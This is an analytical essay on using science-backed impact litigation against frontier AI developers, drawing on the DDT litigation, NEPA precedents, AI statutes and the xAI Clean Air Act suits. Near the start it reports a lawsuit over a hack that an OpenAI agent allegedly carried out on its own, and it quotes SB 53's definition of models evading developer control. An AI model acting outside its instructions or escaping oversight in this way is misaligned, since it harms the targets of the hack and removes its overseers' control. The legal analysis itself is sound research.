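# Whether science-backed impact litigation can work against frontier AI developers

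## Impact litigation and what it would have to achieve

Impact litigation uses lawsuits to change a practice or the law for many people, not only to compensate the plaintiff. Campaigners in the United States have used it against segregated schools and polluters. Starting in the late 1960s, for example, the Environmental Defense Fund brought scientists and lawyers together to restrict the pesticide DDT. Since 2024, plaintiffs have brought such suits against companies that build AI, beginning with families who blame chatbots for the deaths of relatives.

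Two lawsuits filed in November 2026 concern loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's instructions and the developer does not stop it in time. In the first, a coalition of nonprofits asked a California court to block AI development at five companies, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Days later, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over a hack that its AI agent carried out on its own, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It is unclear whether courts can change how these companies handle their most dangerous systems, and much of the answer depends on fairly ordinary points of American civil procedure.

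### Definitions

Harvard Law School describes impact litigation as lawsuits that focus on changing laws or on the rights of specific groups, even where only one individual is involved. European writers more often use the term strategic litigation. *Conceptualising strategic litigation* (van der Pas, 2021) compared descriptions from twenty NGO websites and sixty database results, and found no clear definition in almost a third of the database results. The paper used the rest to build its own definition, which requires legal action, litigants who want a change that goes beyond their own case, and tactical choices to achieve it, such as picking a favourable court or holding an argument back for a better case. The lawyers' motives do not matter, and a case that began as an ordinary claim can become strategic at any point before judgment. A parent's lawsuit over a child's death can therefore be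 impact litigation if it also aims to make the product safer for other children.

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI legislation). Under the law, a frontier developer is "large" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

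The same law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

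Catastrophic-risk practices are the ways a developer trains, tests, contains, secures and releases models, where these affect the risk of mass-casualty or irreversible harm. They include how a company isolates a model while testing its hacking skills, and how it guards the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training and needed to run a copy. They don't include how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager, even though that may lead to a death. The distinction matters because the suits over chatbot deaths are about conversations.

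### What each stage of a lawsuit establishes

A civil suit begins with a complaint. According to the federal judiciary's guide *Civil Cases*, the plaintiff uses it to describe the injury, explain how the defendant caused it and ask the court for relief. Complaints are mostly public and journalists report them at length, but nobody has tested the claims at this stage, so a complaint is evidence only of what the plaintiff's lawyers think they can prove.

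The defendant can reply with a motion to dismiss. According to U.S. Courts, the usual grounds include that the complaint states no claim the law recognizes and that the plaintiff lacks standing, which is the legal entitlement to bring the claim before that court. On the first ground, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then give a remedy. Surviving the motion shows that the legal theory can go forward, but not that a model was defective or hurt anyone. Likewise, a judge can dismiss a suit for lack of standing without considering whether the defendant's models are dangerous.

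The next stage is discovery, in which each side can compel documents and testimony from the other. Lawyers question witnesses under oath in depositions, and the parties often fight over what they must hand over. This may be the most valuable stage of a suit about AI risk, because the developer holds most of the relevant test results, incident logs and internal warnings. After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, by arguing that no factual dispute needs a trial and the law clearly favours that side. A judge who refuses has found only that a jury has something to decide.

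Technical cases also need expert witnesses, and the judge decides which ones the jury may hear. In federal court, the party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A judge can admit an expert on AI deception without endorsing the expert's conclusions, which the other side can still attack in front of the jury. Excluding the plaintiff's expert is not a finding that the model is safe, but it often ends the case because the plaintiff then has no way to prove what caused the harm.

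At trial, the plaintiff must persuade the jury, or a judge sitting alone, that the claim is more likely true than not. This standard is called the preponderance of the evidence. Even when the harm lies in the future, the standard applies to the facts the claim requires. If the claim is that a company took an unreasonable risk, the plaintiff must show that the risk was probably unreasonable, which is much less than showing that a disaster will probably happen. Some claims that ask a court to prevent future harm do require proof that the harm is likely. A verdict decides one dispute on the evidence in that case. It sets no precedent, though it may frighten other defendants into settling.

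Few cases get that far. Judges end many of them by ruling on a motion, and the parties settle many of the rest. A settlement does not establish whether the defendant was at fault, and the public often cannot learn its terms or even that it exists.

The losing party can appeal. Appellate judges decide whether the trial court made a legal error, without hearing the witnesses again. Their published opinions generally bind the courts below them, so an appeal is the stage at which a single suit most clearly changes the law for people who had no part in it. But appeals are slow, and the developer's models will have changed several times before the opinion is issued.

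### Which court, and which plaintiff

Federal courts can hear a civil case only if it raises a question of federal law or the Constitution, involves the US government, or is a dispute between residents of different states over more than $75,000. State courts hear most personal injury and contract claims, and U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts* describes them as the final arbiters of their own states' law. The main legal tools used against AI developers so far, such as product liability, public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, come from state law. A federal judge may still have to apply them when the parties come from different states, but if the state's highest court later interprets the law differently, its interpretation would override the federal judge's.

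Standing rules also differ between federal and state courts. In federal court, the Constitution requires plaintiffs to show an injury in fact, meaning a concrete, personal harm that has happened or is imminent, and redressability, meaning that the court's order would probably remedy the harm. State courts set their own rules, and some are looser. Both November suits were filed in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, so the California Supreme Court would have the final say on questions of California law. The US Supreme Court could still review federal defences, such as a claim that the First Amendment protects the company's conduct or that federal law displaces state law.

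A private plaintiff normally sues over her own loss and must find lawyers willing to carry the cost. A state attorney general sues on behalf of the state, usually needs no personal injury, and can often demand documents before filing anything. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the California attorney general can sue to collect. An attorney general can also ask for broad relief. California's, for example, wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. The weakness of this route is that it depends on an official choosing to act. A citizen who thinks SB 53 is not being enforced can write to the attorney general but cannot sue for the penalty herself.

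### Five ways a suit can change conduct

A lawsuit can change a company's behavior through a court order, damages, forced disclosure, settlement terms, or pressure for legislation.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and it is the only one of these that puts a dangerous practice directly under a judge's control. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order, which lasts at most 14 days. A preliminary injunction can last until a hearing or the end of a trial, and a permanent one may follow if the plaintiff wins. Because AI models change faster than cases move, much may depend on the preliminary injunction. A judge grants one based partly on who seems likely to win, so it is weak evidence that the plaintiff is right.

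A company ordered to pay damages can continue the same conduct. Damages compensate the plaintiff for losses, and courts sometimes add punitive damages to punish and deter. The expectation of further awards is what changes behaviour, because a cost-conscious developer will adopt a precaution that costs less than the liability it expects to avoid.

Disclosure can hurt a company more than a modest damages award, but much of what the parties disclose to each other never becomes public. Reporters have no right to attend depositions, and the material the parties exchange does not automatically become part of the trial record. Outsiders mostly see what the lawyers attach to motions or show the jury. A developer will also have legitimate grounds to ask the court to keep some documents secret, such as those describing how to defeat a model's safeguards.

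In a settlement, the company can promise measures that a judge might have hesitated to impose, such as new tests before release or an outside monitor. It can also pay without promising any changes. Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google settled with the family of a 14-year-old boy who had died, as Axios noted in *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*. The January 2026 settlement left later plaintiffs no finding on whether the chatbot caused his death.

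Lawsuits can also prompt legislators to act. In the same article, the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI regulation, said the chatbot cases could lead to requirements that companies test models for specific harms before deployment. He conceded that these rules would be narrower than the broad safety testing some people want, but said the cases could still break a taboo against regulating AI at all. Efforts to legislate also meet resistance, and the White House was then trying to stop a Utah bill that would have made AI developers disclose their safety and child-protection plans. The Open Society Justice Initiative, in *Strategic Litigation Impacts*, credits litigation with helping to end school segregation but also calls it costly, slow and risky.

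### Who brings the cases

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), founded in 2024, is the organization closest to this subject. *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026), the Berkman Klein Center's notice for a Harvard talk by LASST president Tyler Whitmer, describes it as the first impact-litigation nonprofit for the safe development of AI. LASST concentrates on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. By its own account, its work has been largely public advocacy, records requests and amicus briefs, which are arguments submitted by an outsider to a case. In 2026 it filed an amicus brief in a federal appeals court defending a California law on disclosing AI training data, backed by 28 scholars and civil society groups, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project. LASST also helped organize a coalition that lobbied the attorneys general of California and Delaware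 over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, and says this helped persuade the company to keep its nonprofit in control. The coalition's influence is hard to separate from that of the two attorneys general, who held the legal power.

Tech Justice Law, a nonprofit, represents people who say a technology product injured them. It says in *Ensuring AI Safety* that it filed the first wrongful-death case against an AI chatbot company, in autumn 2024, and that it relies on old doctrines such as product liability and consumer protection. It often works with the Social Media Victims Law Center. According to a Tech Justice Law Project press release, lawyers founded the center in 2021 to sue technology companies over harm to vulnerable users. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, supports similar suits. It says in *Policy in Action* that it helped launch cases against OpenAI, Character.AI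 and Google over what it calls psychosocial harms.

The groups with the most experience suing AI companies have mainly represented people allegedly harmed by chatbots, while the group that focuses on catastrophe has mostly made its arguments without bringing lawsuits itself.

### The argument in four premises

The case for impact litigation as a check on catastrophic-risk practices needs four things to be true:

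1. Someone has the legal right to sue.
2. The developer has breached a duty that a court can enforce.
3. Scientific evidence can prove the breach and the danger it creates.
4. The remedy reaches the dangerous practice itself.

These are conditions for winning a change through the courts. A suit that fails one of them might still make documents public or prompt a statute if it survives long enough.

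Each premise is easier to satisfy alone than with the others. A bereaved parent has an obvious injury, and her lawyers can point to a product and a death, but a judgment in her favour may only require the company to change how its chatbot responds to talk of suicide, not how it contains its next model during training. A nonprofit that asks a court to halt that training is challenging the right practice, but it has to establish its right to sue, identify the rule the developer has broken, and prove the danger of a system that does not yet exist.

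## How the Environmental Defense Fund used science and courts against DDT

The campaign against the insecticide DDT eventually met all four of these conditions. The campaigners lost their first case in 1967 because the judge, who accepted much of their science, could find no legal right for the court to enforce. They succeeded after turning to a federal statute under which the government had to register every pesticide and outsiders could challenge its decisions.

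DDT came into wide use after the Second World War. It kills many kinds of insects cheaply and breaks down slowly, so residues build up along the food chain. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* made DDT's effects on birds widely known in 1962, but landowners had already gone to court. In *Murphy v. Benson* (Bruchhausen, 1958), property owners in New York sued to stop public authorities from spraying DDT on their land to kill gypsy moths. A federal judge refused them a preliminary injunction, and the spraying went ahead in 1957.

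### The Suffolk County suit

The lawsuit that led to the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) began after Carol Yannacone saw dead fish floating on a Long Island millpond, according to *The Suffolk County DDT litigation*, an account on the website of her husband, the lawyer Victor Yannacone. A state chemist concluded in April 1966 that workers for the county's Mosquito Control Commission had dumped two tank-truck loads of DDT into the pond's headwaters. Victor filed suit that month, with Carol as plaintiff on behalf of herself and all the people of Suffolk County.

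The scientists joined through a letter to a newspaper. Charles Wurster, a biologist at Stony Brook, had earlier helped show that DDT sprayed on trees in Hanover, New Hampshire, was killing birds, and the town had agreed to stop. In an interview published as Environmental Defense Fund's *DDT wars and the birth of EDF* (2015), he recalled writing to a local paper about the spraying of Long Island's salt marshes. Yannacone, who was looking for experts to testify, telephoned him the night the letter appeared. Wurster belonged to a small group that met monthly to discuss environmental problems, and its members had already noticed the local ospreys declining. Dennis Puleston, another future founder of EDF, had seen the number of chicks fall from hundreds a year in 1948 to four in 1966.

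Yannacone had no environmental statute to rely on, so he appealed to equity, a judge's power to stop a wrong for which the law offers no other adequate remedy. He also called the spraying a nuisance. He wanted the court to declare that residents had a right to natural resources undiminished by DDT.

The court granted a temporary injunction on 15 August 1966. Wurster remembered this as a victory for the scientists, because the commission had no biologist to answer them. But the judge, Jack Stanislaw, wrote in *Yannacone v. Dennison* (1967) that he had granted the injunction because the county had admitted in its pleadings that DDT did some harm to natural resources.

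At the six-day trial in November, Puleston presented seven watercolours showing how the county's plants and animals depended on one another, and other witnesses explained how DDT moved through them. In his 1967 opinion, Stanislaw accepted that DDT had to some extent caused "extraordinary damage to the resources of this county" and was steadily reducing its wildlife. He also noted that the county had conceded that other chemicals might control the insects, though perhaps at greater cost or less efficiently.

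He dismissed the case anyway. He reasoned that the legislature had validly set up a commission to kill mosquitoes, and that DDT did so. A judge reviewing that kind of decision could ask whether it served a public interest, but could not weigh its benefits against its harms or choose a better chemical. He called the right that Carol Yannacone asserted "too nebulous" to justify intervention and told her to turn to the legislature instead.

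Carol Yannacone got a full trial on her evidence, but she lost because she couldn't show that the commission had broken a rule. Wurster later recalled that the judge had thrown the case out for lack of standing because the plaintiffs had no financial stake, but the opinion doesn't support his account.

The practical result was much better than the legal one. Yannacone's site reports that on the day of the dismissal the commission announced it would not use DDT for at least "a year or two" and probably never again. Wurster said that nobody sprayed it on Long Island afterwards and that the state legislature banned it in 1971. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Our story* dates the state ban to 1970 and credits it largely to testimony from the Suffolk case. It also describes the 1966 injunction as a court-imposed ban and leaves out the dismissal, which makes the case look like a stronger legal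 precedent than it was. Still, the injunction forced the county to do without DDT for about a year, which may have made it easier to give up.

### From Long Island to Wisconsin

The case drew appeals for help from across the country. In 1967 ten people, including Wurster and Yannacone, met in a conference room at Brookhaven National Laboratory and signed the papers to incorporate EDF. They had no office, staff or members. They planned to repeat what had worked in Suffolk County, with scientists supplying the evidence and a lawyer forcing officials to answer it.

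In Michigan, EDF sued towns that sprayed DDT on elms to control Dutch elm disease, the same practice Wurster had studied in Hanover. Several towns agreed to stop, which helped locally but set no precedent.

In Wisconsin, opponents of DDT asked the state's Department of Natural Resources to declare the chemical a water pollutant under state law. They were asking an agency to interpret its own rules, so they did not have to persuade a judge to recognise a new right, as Yannacone had tried to do on Long Island. The hearing opened in Madison in December 1968 and ran into the following May. The Washington Post's obituary of Wurster (2023) called it a "high profile showdown" in which scientists warned regulators about the damage to the state's ecosystem. Lawyers for the pesticide industry cross-examined those scientists, and Yannacone cross-examined the industry's scientists. In 1970 the hearing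 examiner ruled that DDT was a pollutant.

The evidence that DDT harmed birds grew stronger during these years. At first the biologists had falling bird numbers, broken eggs and DDT residues inside the eggs, which suggested DDT was responsible but didn't rule out other causes. Then, as Wurster told Environmental Defense Fund, a scientist in England measured peregrine falcon eggshells in museum collections. Their thickness had stayed constant from 1900 until 1947, when it suddenly dropped by 18%, just after DDT came into use around the world. To test whether this correlation was causal, researchers at the Patuxent Wildlife Research Center in Maryland fed one group of kestrels, which are small falcons, as much DDT as wild birds encountered, and gave a control group clean food. Within one generation, the exposed birds' eggshells were 15% thinner than those of the controls. Wurster regarded this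 as proof of cause and effect.

### Making the government answer

A national ban on DDT had to come from the federal government. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), manufacturers could ship a pesticide between states only if the Secretary of Agriculture had registered it. If no label could make the product safe, the Secretary had to refuse or cancel the registration. Cancellation began with a notice to the manufacturer, who could demand a scientific advisory committee and a public hearing, and the process could easily take more than a year. The Secretary could also suspend a registration at once, but only to prevent "an imminent hazard to the public."

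On 31 October 1969, EDF and other environmental groups submitted a petition with extensive scientific documentation, asking the Secretary to start cancelling every registration of DDT and to suspend them all in the meantime. The Secretary issued cancellation notices for four uses (on shade trees, on tobacco, around the home and in aquatic environments), invited comments on the rest, and did nothing about suspension. Environmental Law Reporter's *Toward a Noisier Spring* (1974) dismissed all four uses as insignificant. EDF went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In a letter to scientists, Environmental Defense Fund (1970) warned that the litigation might fail and asked them to send comments to the department so that it would not hear mainly from manufacturers.

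In *Environmental Defense Fund, Incorporated v. Hardin* (1970), the D.C. Circuit rejected the government's arguments that the groups lacked standing and that the Secretary had made no final decision for judges to review. FIFRA gave a right of review to "any person who will be adversely affected" by an order, and Congress had rejected an amendment that would have limited this right to companies registering pesticides. The groups alleged biological harm to people and other living things. The judges reasoned that people who take in pesticide residues, even unwillingly, resemble other consumers of a regulated product, and that a membership organization can represent them. The Supreme Court has since taken a stricter view of standing.

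The judges conceded that courts are poorly placed to tell an agency what to work on first, but said they would treat the Secretary's silence as a refusal if the delay had exactly the same effect on the petitioners. Otherwise an agency could escape review by never answering. They ordered the Secretary to decide on suspension and give reasons. On the same day, the court ruled on EDF's parallel petition asking the health department for a limit of zero on DDT residues in food. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Finch* (1970), the court held that the petition contained enough data to trigger that department's duties under food law.

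The Secretary reconsidered and again declined to suspend DDT or issue the remaining notices. By the time the case returned to court, the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), under its first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, had taken over responsibility for pesticides. Chief Judge David Bazelon (1971) gave EDF its most important victory in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus*. He concluded from the history and structure of FIFRA that the agency had to issue cancellation notices whenever there was a "substantial question" about a pesticide's safety, after which the manufacturer had to prove the product safe.

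EDF could meet that test with the Secretary's own findings. He had acknowledged that large doses of DDT caused cancer in test animals, that it was toxic to certain birds, bees and fish, and that the effect of small doses on people was unknown. He had concluded that more study was needed. Bazelon answered that the study had to take place within the statutory process, which included a public hearing. So EDF won without having to prove in court that DDT was dangerous.

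The judges were more cautious about suspension. Because they had no evidentiary record and no scientific expertise, they deferred to the Secretary's estimate of how likely the harm was. But they faulted him for never explaining what he counted as an imminent hazard, and sent that question back too. They also approved the government's existing interpretations that a hazard can be imminent even if its effects will not appear for many years, and that the "public" protected by the suspension power includes fish and wildlife. Judge Roger Robb dissented, objecting that the court was in effect managing the Department of Agriculture.

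### The cancellation

Eight days after the ruling, EPA issued cancellation notices for every remaining DDT product, citing the decision. DDT stayed on sale while the manufacturers fought the notices. EPA later put domestic sales for 1970 at just under 12 million pounds.

The hearing lasted seven months, from August 1971 to March 1972. Judge Malcolm Wilkey (1973), in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*, counted 125 witnesses, 365 exhibits and more than 9,000 pages of transcript. An advisory committee of scientists, which the manufacturers had requested, confirmed the hazards and recommended suspending DDT or rapidly reducing its use. The hearing examiner, a specialist in coal mine accidents, recommended keeping nearly all of DDT's registrations.

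Ruckelshaus would normally have delegated the review, but he did it himself and overruled the examiner. On 14 June 1972 he cancelled almost all uses of DDT, with exceptions for public health and agricultural quarantine. He based the decision on DDT's persistence, mobility and tendency to dissolve in fat, along with evidence that it harmed wildlife and might cause cancer in people. He conceded that the alternatives might be more acutely toxic, so he delayed the ban until the end of the year to give users time to learn to handle them properly.

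Both sides appealed and lost. The manufacturers said the ban went too far, and EDF objected to its exceptions. Judge Wilkey asked only whether the record contained substantial evidence for the decision, meaning enough that a reasonable mind could accept it as support. He found that it did, but acknowledged that the same record might also have supported keeping DDT on the market. The judges expressly declined to say whether they would have banned it themselves.

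*Toward a Noisier Spring* reported one environmentalist's view that the DDT case was the first in which a citizens' group permanently stopped a damaging activity nationwide and an appeals court affirmed the result. The article called the litigation an ideal case study in the frustrations of fighting an entrenched industry. Peregrine falcons and bald eagles later recovered enough to come off the endangered species list.

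### The part NEPA played

EDF won against DDT without relying on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. NEPA became law on 1 January 1970, after the Suffolk, Michigan and Wisconsin proceedings had begun and two months after the petition to the Secretary. The 1970 ruling took its standing test from FIFRA. Bazelon's 1971 opinion rests on FIFRA and the general law on judicial review of agencies, and does not cite NEPA.

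In the final appeal, the manufacturers raised NEPA, arguing that the ban was invalid because EPA had not written an environmental impact statement first. Wilkey rejected the argument because the long hearing had already covered everything such a statement would contain.

Some of the confusion may come from a second case called *Environmental Defense Fund v. Hardin*, in which EDF did invoke NEPA. It concerned a plan to kill fire ants by spraying the pesticide Mirex from the air. The judge refused a preliminary injunction, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Judicial Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971).

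### What the campaign needed

Luck helped at several points. Suffolk County admitted the harm before trial and had no biologist to dispute its extent. DDT's most visible victims included the national bird, which made it easier to win public sympathy. Most important, Ruckelshaus reviewed the case himself and disagreed with his examiner. The courts had forced the government to hold a hearing but had not told it what to decide, and on Wilkey's reading another administrator could lawfully have kept DDT on sale.

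Other features were built into the method. In Suffolk County, EDF's founders had persuasive science and a plausible substitute, and they still lost in court. At the federal level they also had a registration to attack and an agency with a duty to respond. The substitute mattered there as well, because FIFRA allowed officials to weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks, and DDT was harder to defend where something else would do the job. The ingredients of the EDF model were:

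- Measured damage that had already happened, with experiments linking it to realistic doses of the chemical.
- A government registration that officials could cancel, under a statute that made the manufacturer prove safety once a substantial question arose.
- An agency that outsiders could petition, and a court that could review its refusal or its silence.
- A right to sue for anyone the agency's decision adversely affected, which organizations could use on behalf of their members.
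- A substitute that let users give up the product without giving up its main benefit.
- Scientists willing to testify and face cross-examination, and lawyers able to keep returning to court for years.

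## What environmental and AI statutes let outsiders enforce

The US government does not make companies register frontier AI models before selling them, so campaigners cannot challenge a registration as EDF did with DDT. They can instead use NEPA to make a federal agency study a project properly, or the Clean Air Act to sue a polluter directly. The new AI laws mostly leave enforcement to officials.

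### What NEPA gives a challenger

NEPA requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that significantly affects the environment. The statement must describe the likely effects, the unavoidable harms if the project goes ahead, and the alternatives. An agency that is unsure whether the effects are significant can start with a shorter environmental assessment, which must contain enough evidence to justify either writing the full statement or skipping it. The duty is procedural, so an agency that has honestly described serious damage can still approve the project.

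NEPA itself doesn't give anyone a right to sue, so challengers rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general federal law that lets judges set aside arbitrary or unlawful agency decisions. A challenger who wins normally gets a court order for the agency to redo its analysis. The practical benefit is often delay, because a judge may block the project in the meantime and its backers may lose money or grow impatient.

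The D.C. Circuit made NEPA a strong tool early on, in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). Under the commission's rules, the boards that held hearings on nuclear power plants could ignore environmental questions unless someone raised them. Judge J. Skelly Wright held that the commission had to consider those questions on its own initiative, and that courts would enforce NEPA's procedures strictly.

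The Supreme Court weakened the tool in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a proposed 88-mile railway in Utah. The federal board that regulates railways had approved the line after a 3,600-page review, according to The New York Times' *Supreme Court Curbs Scope of Environmental Reviews* (2025). The D.C. Circuit found the review inadequate because the board hadn't considered every reasonably foreseeable result. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. It held that the lower court should have deferred substantially to the board, which did not have to study separate projects upstream or downstream of the railway, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in his opinion, which was reprinted in part by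 the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

The decision also makes it harder to delay a project. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that a judge who finds a NEPA violation does not always have to suspend the project while the agency repairs its analysis. In *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* (2025), the appellate lawyer Sean Marotta expected more projects to go ahead even when a court finds an error.

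### Engineered bacteria and the limits of NEPA

The most useful NEPA precedent for AI concerns genetic engineering. In the early 1980s, two Berkeley scientists, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, wanted to put genetically altered bacteria on crops in northern California. The natural bacteria trigger frost, and the scientists hoped their version, which did not, would displace them and protect the plants.

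The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded genetic research at the university, had to approve the experiment. In 1976 NIH had banned the release of engineered organisms outdoors. Its impact statement at the time warned that a dangerous organism might multiply and spread, and that ending the experiments would not then stop it. Two years later NIH let its director make exceptions. Its advisory committee first supported the Berkeley proposal by seven votes to five, with two abstentions. After the scientists cut the sites from six to one, the committee supported it 19 to 0.

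The Foundation on Economic Trends and other groups sued in September 1983. A federal judge stopped the experiment the following May, a week before it was due to begin. Judge Wright upheld that part of the injunction in the D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985). The only record of NIH considering whether the bacteria might spread was a sentence in the committee's minutes, which a reviewer had taken almost word for word from the scientists' application. According to that sentence, few cells would travel and survive. Nobody at NIH had examined what the surviving cells might do.

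Two parts of Wright's reasoning would help someone worried about a catastrophe that has never happened. He refused to let NIH rely on the effects being unknown, because the regulations of the time made high uncertainty itself a reason to write a full impact statement. He also treated the missing analysis as an irreparable injury if the plaintiffs won their case, so they did not have to show that the bacteria would probably damage anything. He quoted a congressional report that described the danger as a "low probability, high consequence risk," which is also how many people describe the worst risks from AI.

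The ruling was still narrower than the plaintiffs wanted. The trial judge had barred NIH from approving any other outdoor release, partly because the agency had never studied the programme as a whole. Wright lifted that ban because careful review of each experiment might be enough, but he told NIH to at least consider a wider study.

The university argued that a court could not stop it, because NEPA binds only federal agencies. Wright answered that a court can stop a non-federal party whose project cannot lawfully begin without federal approval. NIH's rules covered every recombinant DNA experiment at an institution that took NIH money for such research, including experiments with other funding. If NIH's approval was invalid, the university had no permission to proceed.

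That reasoning doesn't apply to a company that takes no NIH money. Companies could voluntarily submit experiments to NIH, and the trial judge declined to block NIH from approving them because he doubted he had jurisdiction. A June 25 ruling in the same litigation confirmed that NIH could review industry proposals but did not have to, according to Pink Sheet, a drug industry trade publication. An order blocking NIH approval would have achieved little anyway, because a company could have run its experiment without asking NIH.

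Wright pointed out that NIH's rules influenced private companies indirectly. Companies followed them voluntarily, some states and localities made them compulsory, and he thought they would probably become the standard for common-law liability. AI developers' safety frameworks could also become a standard for liability if enough of the industry follows them.

When a private firm did need a federal permit, the foundation could challenge the permit, but it lost. EPA had permitted Advanced Genetic Sciences to run an outdoor test under the same pesticide statute that EDF used against DDT, and a judge upheld the permit in 1986, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). Three years later another judge held that NIH did not have to update its impact statement for revised research guidelines, finding that new developments had not raised the risks beyond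 those in the old statement, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Bowen* (1989).

Like the company without NIH funding, a frontier developer that trains a model with its own money needs no federal approval for the training run or the release. Its data centre may need a federal permit, but that probably doesn't help outsiders challenge the model. After *Seven County*, an agency approving, say, a power line to the site could reasonably treat the models as a separate matter. Perkins Coie also notes that NEPA does not require an agency to analyse effects it has no authority to prevent, and an agency that regulates power lines has no authority over training runs.

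### Who enforces the AI statutes

Unlike NEPA, the AI statutes place duties directly on developers. But they give outsiders much less power to enforce those duties than the Clean Air Act, which lets private parties sue companies that violate it.

| Statute | Main duty | Public enforcer | Maximum penalty | Can a member of the public sue to enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA | Federal agencies study environmental effects before acting | None | None | Yes, against the agency, through the Administrative Procedure Act |
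| Clean Air Act | Polluters obtain permits and meet emission limits | EPA and the states | More than $100,000 a day per violation | Yes, against the polluter |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers publish a safety framework and report incidents | State attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | No |
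| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Providers assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

Under SB 53, the only private parties who can sue are employees who work on catastrophic risk, and only if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. Such a suit may make evidence public, but it is about the employee's own treatment and is not a way to make the company follow its framework. Some plaintiffs may also be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers violations of other statutes.

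The EU AI Act lets a panel of independent scientific experts send the Commission a formal alert about a model that may pose a systemic risk. The Commission then decides whether to investigate. The alert resembles EDF's petition against DDT, except that EDF could go to court when the government failed to act.

Illinois has also passed an AI transparency law, SB 315. Legislators can reduce outsiders' power too. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. Such a defence would make damages suits harder to win, and those suits matter more where the public cannot enforce safety rules directly.

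### The suits over xAI's gas turbines

People living near xAI's data centres can enforce a statute themselves. The company powers its Colossus sites, around Memphis, partly with trailer-mounted gas turbines. In June 2025, lawyers for the NAACP, the civil rights organization, gave notice that they intended to sue over at least 35 turbines at the first site, which they said had no air permits. They had commissioned aerial and thermal images to check which turbines were running. According to BOOM's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued For Operating Gas Turbines Without Permits*, a flight on 15 June found 26 turbines there, including three new ones, despite claims that half were being removed.

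xAI later removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reported. The notice may not deserve all the credit if the company already planned to take some away. Still, the result was close to what the NAACP wanted.

The NAACP did sue over the second site, Colossus 2. It filed in federal court in Mississippi on 14 April 2026 over a gas plant in Southaven, just across the state line from Memphis. In its complaint, the NAACP counted at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts and estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). By October the number of turbines had risen to 69, and the NAACP's estimate had passed 5,000 tons. No court has made findings on these allegations.

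Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that it didn't need permits for its turbines because they were mobile and temporary. In many regulatory systems that would have ended the matter, but the Clean Air Act lets private people enforce it through citizen suits.

In June 2026 the Justice Department took xAI's side, asking to intervene in the suit and have it dismissed. It argued that enforcing the Clean Air Act was the government's job and that the data centre mattered to national security, since the military uses versions of xAI's Grok model. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the department intervene but refused to dismiss the suit. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) quotes her as writing that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to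 enforce" the law. She did not consider the national security concerns relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

On 30 October Brown also denied xAI's motion to dismiss. She held that the NAACP had standing under the Act. She rejected xAI's claim that citizen suits unconstitutionally hand the president's enforcement power to private people, reasoning that such plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves. Her ruling that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan removes xAI's main defence on the permits, but she has not yet found the company liable.

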